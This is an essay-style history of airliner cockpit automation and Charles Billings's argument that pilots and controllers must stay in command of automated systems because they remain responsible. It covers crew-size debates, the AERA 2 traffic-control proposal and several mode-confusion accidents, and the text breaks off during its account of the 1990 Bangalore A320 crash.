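# Human-centered automation in aviation and the design of computer systems that keep people responsible

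## How airliners were automated and who answers for a flight

Human-centered automation is designed to work cooperatively with human operators, who remain responsible for managing and directing it. Billings (1991) used the term in this sense in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, which is about airliner cockpits. By 1991 computers could do nearly all of the continuous work of flying an airliner, but the law still held one pilot responsible for the result. In the same years, computer ethicists were asking more generally who is responsible for the outcome when people rely on computers.

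### The machines, on one descent

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet, about 120 nautical miles from its destination. It has to descend, line up with a runway and reach it slowly enough to stop. A pilot flying by hand does this with two sets of controls. The control column (or, in some aircraft, a small sidestick) sets where the nose points and how far the wings bank, and the thrust levers set engine power. The two interact, so if the pilot lowers the nose and leaves the power alone, the aircraft speeds up.

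An autopilot takes over the first job. The earliest ones only kept the wings level. The device Wiley Post used on his solo flight around the world in 1933 also steadied the aircraft in pitch and yaw. Later autopilots could hold a heading and an altitude, then follow a track between radio beacons, and eventually follow two radio beams down to the runway, one for direction and one for slope. On our descent, the pilot sets a heading and an altitude instead of moving the column, and the autopilot works out the movements. Pilots did not welcome all of this at first. Billings records that early autopilots steered so roughly near a beacon that crews, who took pride in a smooth ride, turned that function off.

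An autothrottle controls the engines as the autopilot controls the column, adjusting thrust to hold a chosen speed or power setting.

Pilots give both devices their short-term instructions through the mode control panel, a strip of knobs, buttons and small windows at the top center of the instrument panel. If an air traffic controller clears the flight down to 11,000 feet on a heading of 240 degrees, the pilot dials in both numbers and presses a button to choose how the aircraft will descend. One choice typically reduces the engines to idle and has the autopilot raise or lower the nose to hold the speed. Another has the autopilot hold a fixed rate of descent while the autothrottle controls the speed. Each of these is a mode, a setting that determines how the system interprets inputs and what it does next. A pilot who is mistaken about which mode is active will expect the wrong descent, and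 such mode confusion has contributed to several accidents.

The flight management system, a set of onboard computers, plans further ahead. It plans a route and guides the aircraft along it through the autopilot and autothrottle. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* describes it as the step that joined previously separate systems and made automatic control of an entire flight possible. It holds a database of routes and airports and calculates the aircraft's performance, including its fuel use. The pilots type in the route on a keypad with a small screen before departure. On our flight, the system calculates where the descent should begin and supplies the targets from there. A common rule of thumb is three nautical miles for every thousand feet, which puts the start of the descent roughly 100 miles out.

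If nothing changes, the pilots have little to do except watch. But if the controller assigns a different runway as the aircraft passes 10,000 feet, somebody has to reprogram the descent while the crew is also slowing the aircraft, talking on the radio and looking out for other traffic. Billings cited observations that automation may reduce workload in cruise, when it is already low, and may increase it during climbs and descents near airports, when it is already high. He added that nobody yet knew whether this was inherent in automation or a result of clumsy interfaces.

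Fly-by-wire is a more basic change because it alters how the pilot's controls connect to the aircraft. In older airliners, mechanical or hydraulic links connect the controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the controls send electrical signals to a computer, which drives the surfaces. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies the last few miles of the descent by hand is therefore still flying through computers. Fly-by-wire also lets designers add envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, attitude, angle of attack or load. If the pilot pulls the nose up too far at low speed, the software can stop the movement before the wing stalls. Billings wondered whether pilots who believed they were protected would eventually pay less attention to the limits.

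### From three in the cockpit to two

Earlier crews were larger. Better radios removed the need for a radio operator, and automatic navigation equipment replaced the navigator. That left the captain, the first officer and the flight engineer, who operated and monitored the electrical, hydraulic, fuel and air systems from a separate panel.

Manufacturers removed the flight engineer's job partly by simplifying the systems the engineer managed and partly by automating them. In presentations in NASA's *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (1990), Boeing counted 107 lines in the normal checklists of its older, three-crew 747s and 34 in those of the two-crew 747-400. Douglas reported that one electrical fault required 13 to 16 steps from the crew of a DC-10 but none from the crew of an MD-11 in automatic mode, because the aircraft reconfigured itself.

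By then, the DC-9-10 and the BAC-111 had been flying with two pilots since the mid-1960s. But crew size was also a labor issue. *Aviation's Safeguard*, a paper by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, acknowledges that the first Boeing 737s flew with crews of three partly because of the union's own policy. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the DC-9-80 for a crew of two in August 1980, the union objected strongly. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union. The agreement averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

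The task force had three members from outside the airlines and the unions, and was given 120 days to do its work. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Supporters of a third crew member told them that workload could reach saturation in a crew of two, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that a third person looking out helped to avoid collisions. They also complained that the FAA had left mental workload out of its tests. Supporters of a crew of two replied that a third person with little to do gets bored and distracts the others, and that distractions should be kept out of the cockpit.

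McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, unanimously supported two-person crews. They found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots, judged that the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310 potentially could be as well, and concluded that safety did not justify adding a third person to any of them. Their statistics support this less firmly than their wording suggests. Two-crew aircraft made 42 percent of scheduled airline passenger departures in 1980, and US carriers had no fatal accidents in more than four million passenger operations that year. But three-crew aircraft had none either, so that year's record does not show which crew size was safer. McLucas and colleagues themselves warned against reading a causal link into the longer decline in accidents.

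Their decision has lasted. International regulations still require at least two pilots on a large commercial aircraft, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. To support the decision, they wrote that automation on the DC-9-80 had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature or the pilot's role. Billings disagreed ten years later. He thought that a pilot who used to fly the aircraft and now programs and monitors the equipment that flies it has a different job.

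### The pilot in command

The law on who is responsible for a flight did not change as automation changed the pilot's job. Every flight has a pilot in command, who on an airliner is normally the captain. Under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, this pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the same section allows the pilot to break the other operating rules in Part 91 as far as necessary to deal with it. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

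That sentence involves both responsibility and authority. Responsibility here is legal, meaning that the pilot in command is the one who answers to the regulator for how the flight went. Authority is the recognized right to decide and to overrule others. On our descent, the captain can take the controls from the first officer or refuse a clearance that would endanger the aircraft. Billings says the pilot has essentially unlimited authority in order to meet that responsibility.

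Section 91.3 makes no exception for the autopilot. If the flight management system steers our airliner toward the wrong beacon because somebody chose the wrong entry from its database, the captain is still responsible for the operation of the aircraft. An airline or a manufacturer may also face claims in court, which the rule does not settle. A regulation also cannot guarantee control, which is the ability to bring about or prevent an outcome. Control depends on the equipment and on whether the pilot understands what it is doing.

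### Whether to automate

Researchers had doubts about automation before the task force was formed. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate most cockpit functions, so the useful question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone beyond the optimal level.

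They saw benefits in automation, and credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain, with dramatically reducing such accidents. They also understood why airlines wanted more automation. Jet fuel had risen from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and an analysis of one large US carrier suggested that a 3 percent fuel saving could raise profits by 23 percent. But they disputed the assumption that automation removes human error.

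Their best example is the crash of a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, after takeoff from Los Angeles. The aircraft had a device that detects a loss of engine power and automatically turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, which reduces drag. It was meant to keep a crew under pressure from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. This led the crew to make that very mistake and shut down the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people were killed.

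Wiener and Curry also described a Texas International DC-9 that had reached about 150 knots on its takeoff run at Denver when a false stall warning sounded. The crew chose to stop, ran off the end of the runway and badly damaged the aircraft. Wiener and Curry pointed out that if the decision had been automated, a distant software designer would have made it, and they left readers to decide whether that was comforting.

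The paper describes these individual cases but gives no accident rates comparing more and less automated aircraft. The cases show that automation can cause new kinds of accident, but not that it causes more accidents than it prevents, so the suggestion that automation had gone too far remained unproven.

### The 1989 plan and Billings

In April 1989 the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US carriers, raised similar worries in a national plan for improving safety through human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The plan listed automation first. The association wrote that the industry had assumed in the 1970s and early 1980s that it should automate as much as possible, but that incidents and accidents had since cast doubt on this. Its fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks belong to the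 machine and which to the pilot. It assumed that people would keep managing the aviation system until at least 2010, and wanted automation designed to assist them.

Charles Billings, a physician who had specialized in aviation medicine, had helped set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Pilots and controllers use the system to report incidents in confidence. By 1991 he had spent 35 years working with pilots, operators, air traffic controllers and manufacturers. He said the association's plan was a large part of his motivation for writing his memorandum, though the ideas were older than the plan. When he and his NASA colleague Curtis Graeber presented an early version in October 1989, they said the work behind it had been going on for nearly a decade. They started from the pilot's responsibility for safety and concluded that the pilot must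 be in command.

Billings saw no evidence that flying had become less safe as airliners were automated, and some evidence that it had become safer. Two-person, highly automated aircraft had by then been in service for ten years, during which US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. A 1988 workshop of industry, NASA and FAA representatives went further, concluding that automation had substantially improved safety. One carrier told the workshop that it had flown the Boeing 767 since 1982 without a damaging accident or incident. By Boeing's own figures, the rate of crew-caused accidents for the 757 and 767 was less than a tenth of that for the much older 707. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of automation, since the newer aircraft also had better engines and instruments and flew in a better-equipped air traffic system. Still, the record was evidence against the claim that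 automation had made flying more dangerous overall.

Billings wrote the memorandum because the average accident rate hid two opposite trends. Accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground had dropped sharply since the warning system was introduced in 1975, but a new class of accident had appeared, arising from the interaction between crews and their automation. He also expected passenger numbers to grow by 75 percent by the end of the century, and more flying at a constant accident rate would mean more crashes.

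### Computer ethics around 1990

Computer ethics was a young field at this time and had little to do with aircraft. The philosopher James Moor had argued in 1985 that computers keep creating situations for which people have no settled policy, and that the field's work was to supply one. Responsibility was one of these gaps, since a computer can take part in a decision that harms somebody but cannot sensibly be blamed for it. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that only people can be morally responsible, and that designers should build systems accordingly. During the 1990s Friedman began a broader program, value-sensitive design, which treats human values as design requirements alongside speed, cost and reliability. Designers who follow it ask early on whom a system will affect, including people who will never use it, and which of their values are at stake, such as privacy or autonomy.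 They then examine how particular technical choices support or damage those values, while the choices are still easy to change.

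## Billings's argument that responsibility requires command

Billings argued that pilots must command the automation because they are responsible for the flight. From this he derived a set of requirements for the people who design the automation.

### The steps of the argument

In outline, Billings argued in 1991 that:

1. People bear the final responsibility for safe flight operations.
2. They must therefore be in command of them.
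3. Nobody can command an operation effectively without being involved in it.
4. Nobody can stay involved without information.
5. Operators must be able to monitor the automation.
6. The automation must therefore behave predictably.
7. The automation must also monitor the operators.
8. Each part of the system, human or machine, needs to know what the others intend.

Responsibility in this argument means the legal responsibility that the federal regulations assign. Billings called it axiomatic in civil aviation and did not argue for it.

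The dictionary definition of "command" that Billings used includes both the power to control and the authority to give orders. A person can have one without the other. For example, a captain asleep in the crew bunk on a long flight keeps her authority but controls nothing. Billings's step from responsibility to command requires only authority. Involvement and information are really requirements for control, because they allow a pilot to use that authority. Billings marked this shift from authority to control when he wrote that an operator must be involved in order to command "effectively."

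Billings thought pilots could be involved without flying by hand, since managing the people and machines that do the flying is also an active role, provided the tasks are meaningful. He thought some crews had got into trouble because they were too remote from what the machine was doing. He wanted pilots to receive a continuing flow of information, but warned that too much could be at least as dangerous as too little.

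Billings argued that pilots need to monitor the automation both to stay aware of the situation and because automated systems fail. Digital computers, he wrote, are likely to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times. The automation must therefore be predictable in normal operation, because a pilot detects a fault by comparing what the machine does with a mental model of what it normally does. Suppose an autopilot always starts to level off 1,000 feet before the selected altitude. A pilot who sees it descend past that point at full speed knows that something is wrong. If the leveling-off point depended on a calculation she could not see, she would learn very little from the same observation.

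The requirement that machines monitor people comes instead from the fact that people make mistakes, and Billings could have defended it even if pilots had no special responsibility. He saw that it would be hard to meet in full, because a computer cannot distinguish a pilot's deliberate decision to do nothing from a failure to act.

Monitoring in either direction works only if the monitor knows what the other party is trying to do. In normal operations, pilots tell controllers their intentions by filing a flight plan, and controllers reply with a clearance. In an emergency, this exchange fails. Billings cited a study of incident reports in which handling an in-flight emergency led to a further problem about a third of the time, most often involving other aircraft. He thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems, but conceded that he could not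 prove it from the reports.

Billings called every requirement after command a corollary. Involvement and information do follow from the need to command effectively, but the remaining requirements also depend on the premise that machines and people both fail.

### From an assumption to a premise

In the 1991 memorandum, Billings includes responsibility as an assumption in the text and begins the formal list of principles with command. Over the next six years, he made the order of the two explicit as he extended the argument beyond the cockpit.

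*Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) covers the aviation system as a whole, including the automation of air traffic management. Billings widened the scope again in *Aviation Automation* (1997). The publisher describes the book as an expansion and revision of his technical papers, and it includes chapters on the responsibility and authority of people and machines and on automated systems in other fields.

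Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, worked on the book as Billings's research assistant at Ohio State University. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, written in 2014 for people who work in air traffic management, he cites the book and applies its argument to controllers. The premise is that controllers are responsible for separating aircraft and keeping traffic flowing safely. The axiom is that they must remain in command of the traffic, and the other requirements follow as corollaries.

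In February 1997 Billings presented the argument to computer scientists in a plenary talk at a National Science Foundation workshop on human-centered systems. The talk now circulates as a blog repost, and *Automation and intelligent systems* (2011) lists it under the title "Issues Concerning Human-Centered Intelligent Systems." Billings told the audience that some of their position papers terrified him. He then laid out the same premise, axiom and corollaries for human-machine systems in general, arguing that aviation's lessons would apply elsewhere.

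The premise had become stronger as well as more general. In 1991, Billings wrote that the operator had "ultimate" responsibility, which allows others to be responsible too, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective part. In the talk, he said operators are "entirely" responsible for outcomes. He gave no argument for the stronger wording, and it is inaccurate for aviation, where manufacturers and airlines can also face claims after an accident.

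Billings also gave a more demanding account of authority in the talk. He said that people must have full authority over their systems, which he defined as having the means to intervene constructively. By that definition, a legal right to overrule the machine is not enough without the controls to do it. He warned that a line or two of source code might be enough to remove a person's authority over an aircraft. The regulations would not have to change, and the pilot would remain just as responsible.

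### Fairness and recovery

Billings had two reasons for wanting people in command, though he did not distinguish between them. First, a person cannot fairly be held responsible for something she has no authority over. Second, automation fails in ways nobody predicted, and someone has to take over when it does.

Billings's fairness reason in the memorandum is that if pilots and controllers are to remain responsible for safe operation, they must keep the authority to command it. Dekker remembers him saying more bluntly that you cannot hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Dekker published this four years after Billings died, so the wording may be partly Dekker's, but the idea matches the memorandum. "Cannot" has to mean "cannot fairly" here, because a court or regulator can hold someone responsible for what she could not control.

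Billings treated the need to recover from automation failures as separate from the operators' statutory responsibility, introducing it with the words "apart from." Like any machine, automation can break, and people then have to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep the operation safe until the automation works again. He therefore proposed a practical rule that nobody should use automation to run an aircraft or an air traffic system in a way that people could not manage if the automation failed.

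Aircraft also fail in ways their designers did not foresee. One of Billings's examples was the United Airlines DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989 after an engine failed catastrophically. The failure disabled the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces, so the crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and many of the people on board survived. Billings thought people could reason under uncertainty and pick out a signal in noise in a way that computers could not match at the time and perhaps never would.

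The difference between the two reasons becomes important as automation improves. Let *p* be the chance, per flight, of an automation failure that would cause an accident unless the pilot put it right, and *r* the chance that the pilot succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that a pilot who can overrule the automation causes an accident by overruling it when it was working properly. Leaving the pilot in command makes the flight safer only if

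*p* × *r* > *q*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100,000, *r* is 90 percent and *q* is 1 in a million. Command then prevents nine accidents per million flights and causes one. If engineers reduce *p* to 1 in 10 million and nothing else changes, command prevents only 0.09 accidents per million flights and still causes one. But *r* would probably fall too, because pilots would get less practice at taking over.

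The fairness argument doesn't depend on any of these quantities. If the automation fails once in 10 million flights, the captain of that flight still has to answer for it, and the rarity of failures doesn't make it any fairer to have denied her the authority to act. Better machines therefore weaken the argument for command based on recovery, but not the one based on fairness.

Billings came close to saying this himself. He wrote that automation which bypasses the operators will reduce their ability to recover from its failures. He said the aviation community could consider another view only if designers first proved conclusively that such failures would not occur. Evidence about reliability could in principle meet that extremely high standard, but it would have no bearing on whether the captain had been treated fairly.

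The fairness argument also has a weakness. It requires only that responsibility and authority go together, so either giving the pilot more authority or relieving the pilot of responsibility would satisfy it. To show that both belong with the pilot, Billings also needed either the recovery argument or the fact that the law holds the pilot responsible.

Both reasons appear in the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard that draws heavily on Billings. One of the chapter's mandatory rules, "Place user in command," reads "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role." The explanation, which cites the 1997 book, is that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail.

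The same chapter has a weaker, advisory rule that automation should not be able to veto a user's actions unless the user has too little time to decide. That exception makes sense if the point of command is recovery, because someone who has no time to decide cannot recover anything. But it doesn't make the arrangement fairer, because under the first rule the user is still responsible for the task, even during the seconds when the machine can veto their actions.

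Some people have justified the human role only by the need to recover from failures. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, bases the role on the fact that no complex system can be guaranteed never to fail, so the controller supervises the automation and steps in when necessary. A reader who accepted only that explanation would have to reconsider the controller's role whenever the equipment improved.

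### Accountable and subordinate automation

Billings also listed ten attributes that human-centered automation should have, arranged in five pairs. He credited the arrangement to Delmar Fadden of Boeing, who had pointed out that increasing one attribute in a pair often reduces the other. The pair most closely tied to responsibility is "accountable" and "subordinate."

Billings called automation accountable if it could explain its actions on request, in terms that made sense to the pilot. In ordinary English, an accountable person also has to answer for what happens, but accountable automation in Billings's sense takes none of the blame. Older autopilots hardly needed this attribute, since they acted only on specific, immediate instructions from the crew. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, however, rearranged its own fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems after certain failures. Pilots could call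 up a diagram showing the fault and the new arrangement, and could undo the change by switching the system to manual, although the procedures did not encourage this.

A pilot about to hit another aircraft has no time to read an explanation. Billings suggested two solutions. The system can give its reasons in advance, as collision-avoidance equipment does when it shows nearby traffic before telling the pilot to climb or descend. Otherwise, pilots need to understand and accept the system's rules well enough beforehand that they need no explanation when it acts.

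Subordinate automation ranks below the pilot. Billings wrote that it should never assume command except in situations defined in advance, and that even then the pilot should be able to overrule it easily. The two attributes are in tension because the more independently a machine acts, the more it needs to explain. There is little to explain when it does only what the pilot has just told it to do. But a machine that acts independently could explain every action perfectly and still leave the pilot unable to change any of them.

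Billings called that last possibility insubordination. His example was an electronic engine controller that cut an engine's power to idle when it detected that the engine was turning too fast. It did this whether or not the other engines were running, and the crew could not disable the feature. This protects the engine, but a pilot who has already lost one engine may be willing to ruin the other to reach a runway, and she is responsible for the flight. Billings described the controller as potentially insubordinate because its designers had given it an action she could not override.

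Billings compared the extreme case of automation to HAL, the spaceship computer that turns against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thought such automation was almost technically possible, but philosophically unacceptable as long as human operators remain responsible for the outcome. The objection rests on fairness, so it would apply even to a HAL that never malfunctioned.

Although Billings wanted automation to be subordinate to the pilot, he allowed for cases in which it might not carry out a command. He thought that automation should not fly an aircraft into a stall or into the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then." He also wanted designers either to block automatic modes that were unsafe in the circumstances or to warn the pilot about them. He was more protective of the pilot's authority over the aircraft itself, and wanted designers to have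 compelling reasons before they stopped a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's normal operating limits.

The other pairs describe what a pilot needs in order to exercise command:

- **Predictable and adaptable.** Automation that adjusts to circumstances is harder to anticipate. Some high-performance aircraft climbed so quickly toward a selected altitude that pilots doubted the autopilot would stop there. They intervened to slow the climb, which switched off the function that would have leveled the aircraft.
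- **Comprehensible and flexible.** More options suit more pilots but are harder to understand. Studies found that pilots of advanced military strike aircraft used only some of the available attack modes and became very good at those.
- **Dependable and informative.** A perfectly dependable system might not need to report on itself at all. Since no system is perfect, pilots need reports, but each additional report is one more that they may miss or that may be wrong.
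- **Error-resistant and error-tolerant.** Billings treated these as complementary. An error-resistant system makes a mistake hard to commit, for example by asking for confirmation before a pilot closes the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft in flight, which crews had done at least twice. An error-tolerant system limits the damage once someone has made the mistake.

When these attributes conflict, Billings wanted designers to err on the side of keeping the human operator in the loop. He reasoned that a pilot who has been involved throughout the flight will be there to help it recover when something goes wrong.

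### AERA 2

The memorandum illustrates the argument with AERA 2 (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control), a system that the FAA expected to have in operation in 1999. The engineering organization MITRE had described how controllers would work with it, and Billings quoted the description at length.

Aircraft at the time mostly followed fixed airways, which cross at known points where a controller can watch for conflicts. AERA 2 would let more aircraft fly their preferred routes. Conflicts could then arise almost anywhere, and MITRE accepted that controllers would have to depend on the computer to find them and propose solutions. Controllers were to treat every alert as valid, even though some would later prove unnecessary. They were to use the automation as much as possible and assume that a proposed solution would work if the computer had found no problem with it, but they remained responsible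 for keeping aircraft apart.

Suppose two airliners are due to cross at 35,000 feet in fifteen minutes, and the computer proposes turning one of them 20 degrees to the left. The controller is formally free to refuse, but MITRE's case for the system was that she could not reliably find such conflicts herself. Without independent information, she has no basis for rejecting the proposal, so in practice she approves it, and she is responsible if the aircraft then come too close.

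Billings doubted that controllers would have more than limited authority under this arrangement, but he was sure they would remain fully responsible. Under his chain of requirements, controllers' lack of information leaves them involved only as a formality, so they command very little.

The two reasons for command also apply differently to AERA 2. If the computer really did find conflicts better than people could, letting controllers overrule it might have made collisions more likely, so the recovery reason would support command only when the computer failed. The fairness reason would count against the arrangement however accurate the computer was. According to Dekker, Billings objected on grounds of fairness in the mid-1990s to free flight, a later proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes. Its supporters also accepted that controllers would miss some conflicts, and Billings replied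 that people would still hold the controller responsible in the end. He also regarded limits on a controller's authority as a sign that the people who built and managed the system did not trust her.

Still, Billings was judging a plan, and no operating experience existed to test his argument. MITRE described a computer that would offer solutions to a controller, and a good display might have shown her enough to question them. In 1997 the National Research Council still described air traffic control as largely manual. AERA 2 is good evidence that engineers were prepared to automate most of a task while leaving people responsible for it, but it doesn't show how controllers would have coped.

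### Whether designers could answer instead

If fairness requires only that responsibility and authority belong to the same people, the FAA could have fixed AERA 2 by making its designers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The designers chose how the computer would find conflicts and what it would propose, so they arguably had more influence over the result than a controller who could do little except agree.

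Billings did not discuss this option directly. He took the existing allocation of responsibility as given, which is reasonable in a memorandum on building cockpits under existing law but does not justify that law. His only remaining argument against changing it is the recovery reason. A designer can pay compensation and correct the software for later flights, but she cannot land an aircraft in trouble, as the crew of the DC-10 did at Sioux City, because she is at a desk and may have finished her work ten years earlier.

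This reply works well for failures that nobody foresaw, but poorly for those a designer should have foreseen. If a software error turns an aircraft toward a mountain with no indication to the crew, the designers had the better chance to prevent the accident, and it seems right that they answer for their part in it. The 1991 argument allows this, because "ultimate" responsibility is compatible with a manufacturer answering for its design and a captain for how she used it. The premise of the 1997 talk doesn't allow that division, and Billings would have done better to keep the older wording.

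If responsibility were shared in this way, the captain would still need authority over her share, and the law would have to determine who controlled what. For now, the US rule is simpler. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett identifies a gap between authority and responsibility in current regulations, since Part 91.3 makes even a remote pilot legally responsible for the outcome of a flight, however much automation is in use. MITRE itself now sees value in the older literature. *Lessons Lost*, its 2021 review, cites Billings and urges designers of autonomous aviation systems to apply what the industry learned about automation in the twentieth century.

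If automation became so reliable that a pilot's ability to recover from its failures no longer added any safety, and manufacturers accepted full responsibility for it, Billings's argument would no longer justify keeping a pilot in command. He would probably have replied that neither condition was close to being met. That was true of airliners in 1991, but technology and law can change.

### Whether "human-centered" means one thing

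Billings thanked Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for help with the drafts of the 1991 memorandum. In 1995 Sheridan published a paper on whether human-centered automation was an oxymoron or common sense. He observed that people used the phrase to mean several things: giving humans the tasks they do best, keeping them in the control loop, leaving them the final authority over the machine, making their work easier and more satisfying, or reducing human error.

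These aims conflict. The surest way to reduce a pilot's errors in a task may be to automate it, but that takes her out of the loop. Keeping her in the loop on a ten-hour ocean crossing may mean giving her work she finds tedious. A designer told only to be human-centered could defend either choice in each case.

Most of these meanings appear in Billings. He wanted pilots in command and involved, he worried about boredom, and he wrote that automation's most important purpose was to make the aviation system more resistant to error and more tolerant of it. But he noticed at least one of the conflicts, which is that a system that resists errors may also resist a pilot who deliberately breaks a normal operating practice in an emergency. He would leave the pilot the authority to do so and rely on error tolerance to limit the harm if she was wrong. That puts command above error prevention, and it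 fits his general instruction to settle conflicts in favor of the human operator.

Sheridan's criticism is right about the phrase but only partly right about Billings, who did rank the aims. But the ranking is only as strong as the reasons for it. Where recovery by a pilot no longer adds much safety, fairness is the only reason left to put command before preventing errors, and passengers might reasonably prefer to have the errors prevented.

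The phrase was also used without the ranking. When the National Research Council introduced it in 1997, it quoted the part of Billings's definition about working cooperatively with human operators but left out the part about the responsibility they keep. The FAA standard explains the term as automation that supports users where appropriate, rather than automation installed because the technology is available. A system like AERA 2 could satisfy either description.

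## Mode confusion and its accidents

Billings argues that a captain who does not know what the automation is doing cannot command it effectively, however much legal authority she has. Mode confusion is one form of this problem, in which an operator believes one mode is active when another is. Between 1990 and 1994, 443 people died in three airliner crashes in which mode confusion probably played some part, although investigators could not prove it in every case.

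### Mode error and mode awareness

The psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors in the early 1980s, as part of his work on the slips people make in everyday life and at computers. In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in the mode she thinks the machine is in, but the machine is in another mode, where the same action has a different effect. Many examples came from text editors of the time, in which pressing a key typed a letter in one mode and issued a command in another. Someone who forgot which mode she was in could delete lines while believing she was typing.

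In 1983 Norman suggested three remedies for mode errors. Designers could do without modes, mark them distinctly, or make the commands in each mode different enough that one given in the wrong mode would do no harm. Airliner designers can hardly do without modes, because pilots need more than one way to descend, but they could use the other two remedies.

In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with automation, used "mode awareness" to mean a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behavior of automated systems. A pilot can read the name of the active mode correctly and still lack mode awareness if she cannot tell what the aircraft will do in that mode. Failures of mode awareness also include errors in which the pilot does nothing, for example because the automation has changed mode by itself and she has not noticed. A pilot who knows only the name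 of the active mode can answer at best the first of the three questions that, according to Rudisill, Earl Wiener found pilots most often asked about cockpit automation: what is it doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

Pilots become confused about modes in several ways. The simplest is to make a wrong selection, by turning the knob beside the intended one or pressing a lever by accident.

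A mode can also change without a command from the pilot. Many of these changes are routine, but some can surprise the crew. During a descent to 11,000 feet, for example, the autopilot changes by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft, and then to one that holds the altitude. In 1994 the crew of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse simulated an engine failure during takeoff. As Rudisill describes it, the autopilot changed to a mode that had no limit on pitch, and raised the nose to 32 degrees. The aircraft lost speed and stalled before the crew could take over, and the crash was fatal. Airbus later limited the pitch in that mode.

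The last route is an input whose meaning depends on the mode, as in Norman's text editors. Pilots of the Airbus A320 used one knob to set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on which mode was active. Setting the digits 33 could therefore command a gentle slope of 3.3 degrees or a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The large number of possible mode changes makes the automation harder to learn. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes how Vakil and Hansman counted the independent paths through the automated systems of four Boeing models, from the 727 to the 777. The logic for changing modes was extremely complex by this measure, and the changes with the most paths were the ones pilots identified as troublesome in a survey.

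### The earlier mishaps that Billings cited

Automation can contribute to an accident without any mode confusion. If a component breaks, the automation may do the wrong thing even in the right mode. A pilot who has lost her manual skill through lack of practice may know what the automation is doing, switch it off and then fly badly. The three problems need different remedies. Better maintenance would not help a pilot who has misread the mode of a working aircraft, and more practice at flying by hand would help her only if it made her quicker to take over.

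Billings drew some of these distinctions in 1991 when he chose mishaps to support his memorandum, putting an Aeromexico flight among the cases in which automation had worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. In November 1979 the aircraft, a DC-10, was climbing toward 31,000 feet over Luxembourg on autopilot, quite possibly in a mode that held vertical speed instead of airspeed. Aircraft climb less well in thin air, so an autopilot that holds a fixed rate of climb may have to give up airspeed. The DC-10 slowed to 226 knots, 15 knots below the speed at which it would start to shake. The crew shut down one engine, and the aircraft slowed further and stalled. They recovered after losing thousands of feet, checked that the aircraft was working and flew on to Miami. No one discovered until after they arrived that parts of both outboard elevators were missing.

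Unreliable equipment contributed to a 1984 accident in which a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 overran a runway in New York. The plane's autothrottle had been giving trouble for about a month and did not slow the aircraft for landing. The crew relied on it anyway, crossed the start of the runway 50 knots too fast and touched down more than halfway along it. The aircraft ended up in the water beyond.

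In the third case, a China Airlines 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985 when one engine lost power. The autopilot could resist the resulting turn with the ailerons but not the rudder. It held one wing down while the aircraft slowed, which hid how close the crew were to losing control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived to 9,500 feet before he regained control. The autopilot had not changed mode in this case, and the pilots needed to know how near it was to its limits.

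### Bangalore, 1990

The most recent mishap in Billings's memorandum was the crash of Indian Airlines flight 605 on February 14, 1990. The A320 from Bombay was approaching Bangalore in clear weather. Captain C.A. Fernandez was flying from the left seat on his first route check for promotion to command, and Captain Gopujkar was supervising him from the right. A High Court judge led the inquiry. *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (Bhat, 1990) examines the last seconds of the flight in detail.

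About 40 seconds before impact, the aircraft was descending at a vertical speed the pilots had selected, and the autothrottle was adjusting the engines to hold the airspeed. At a height of about 512 feet, Fernandez asked for a vertical speed of 700 feet per minute. Within about ten seconds the aircraft was in idle/open descent, a mode that leaves the engines at idle and controls the airspeed with the nose. Crews normally use it to descend from cruising height. Close to the runway, a pilot cannot lower the nose very far, and if he holds the aircraft up toward its approach path instead, it slows down. Flight 605 slowed from 132 knots to 106 in 26 seconds and sank below the path.

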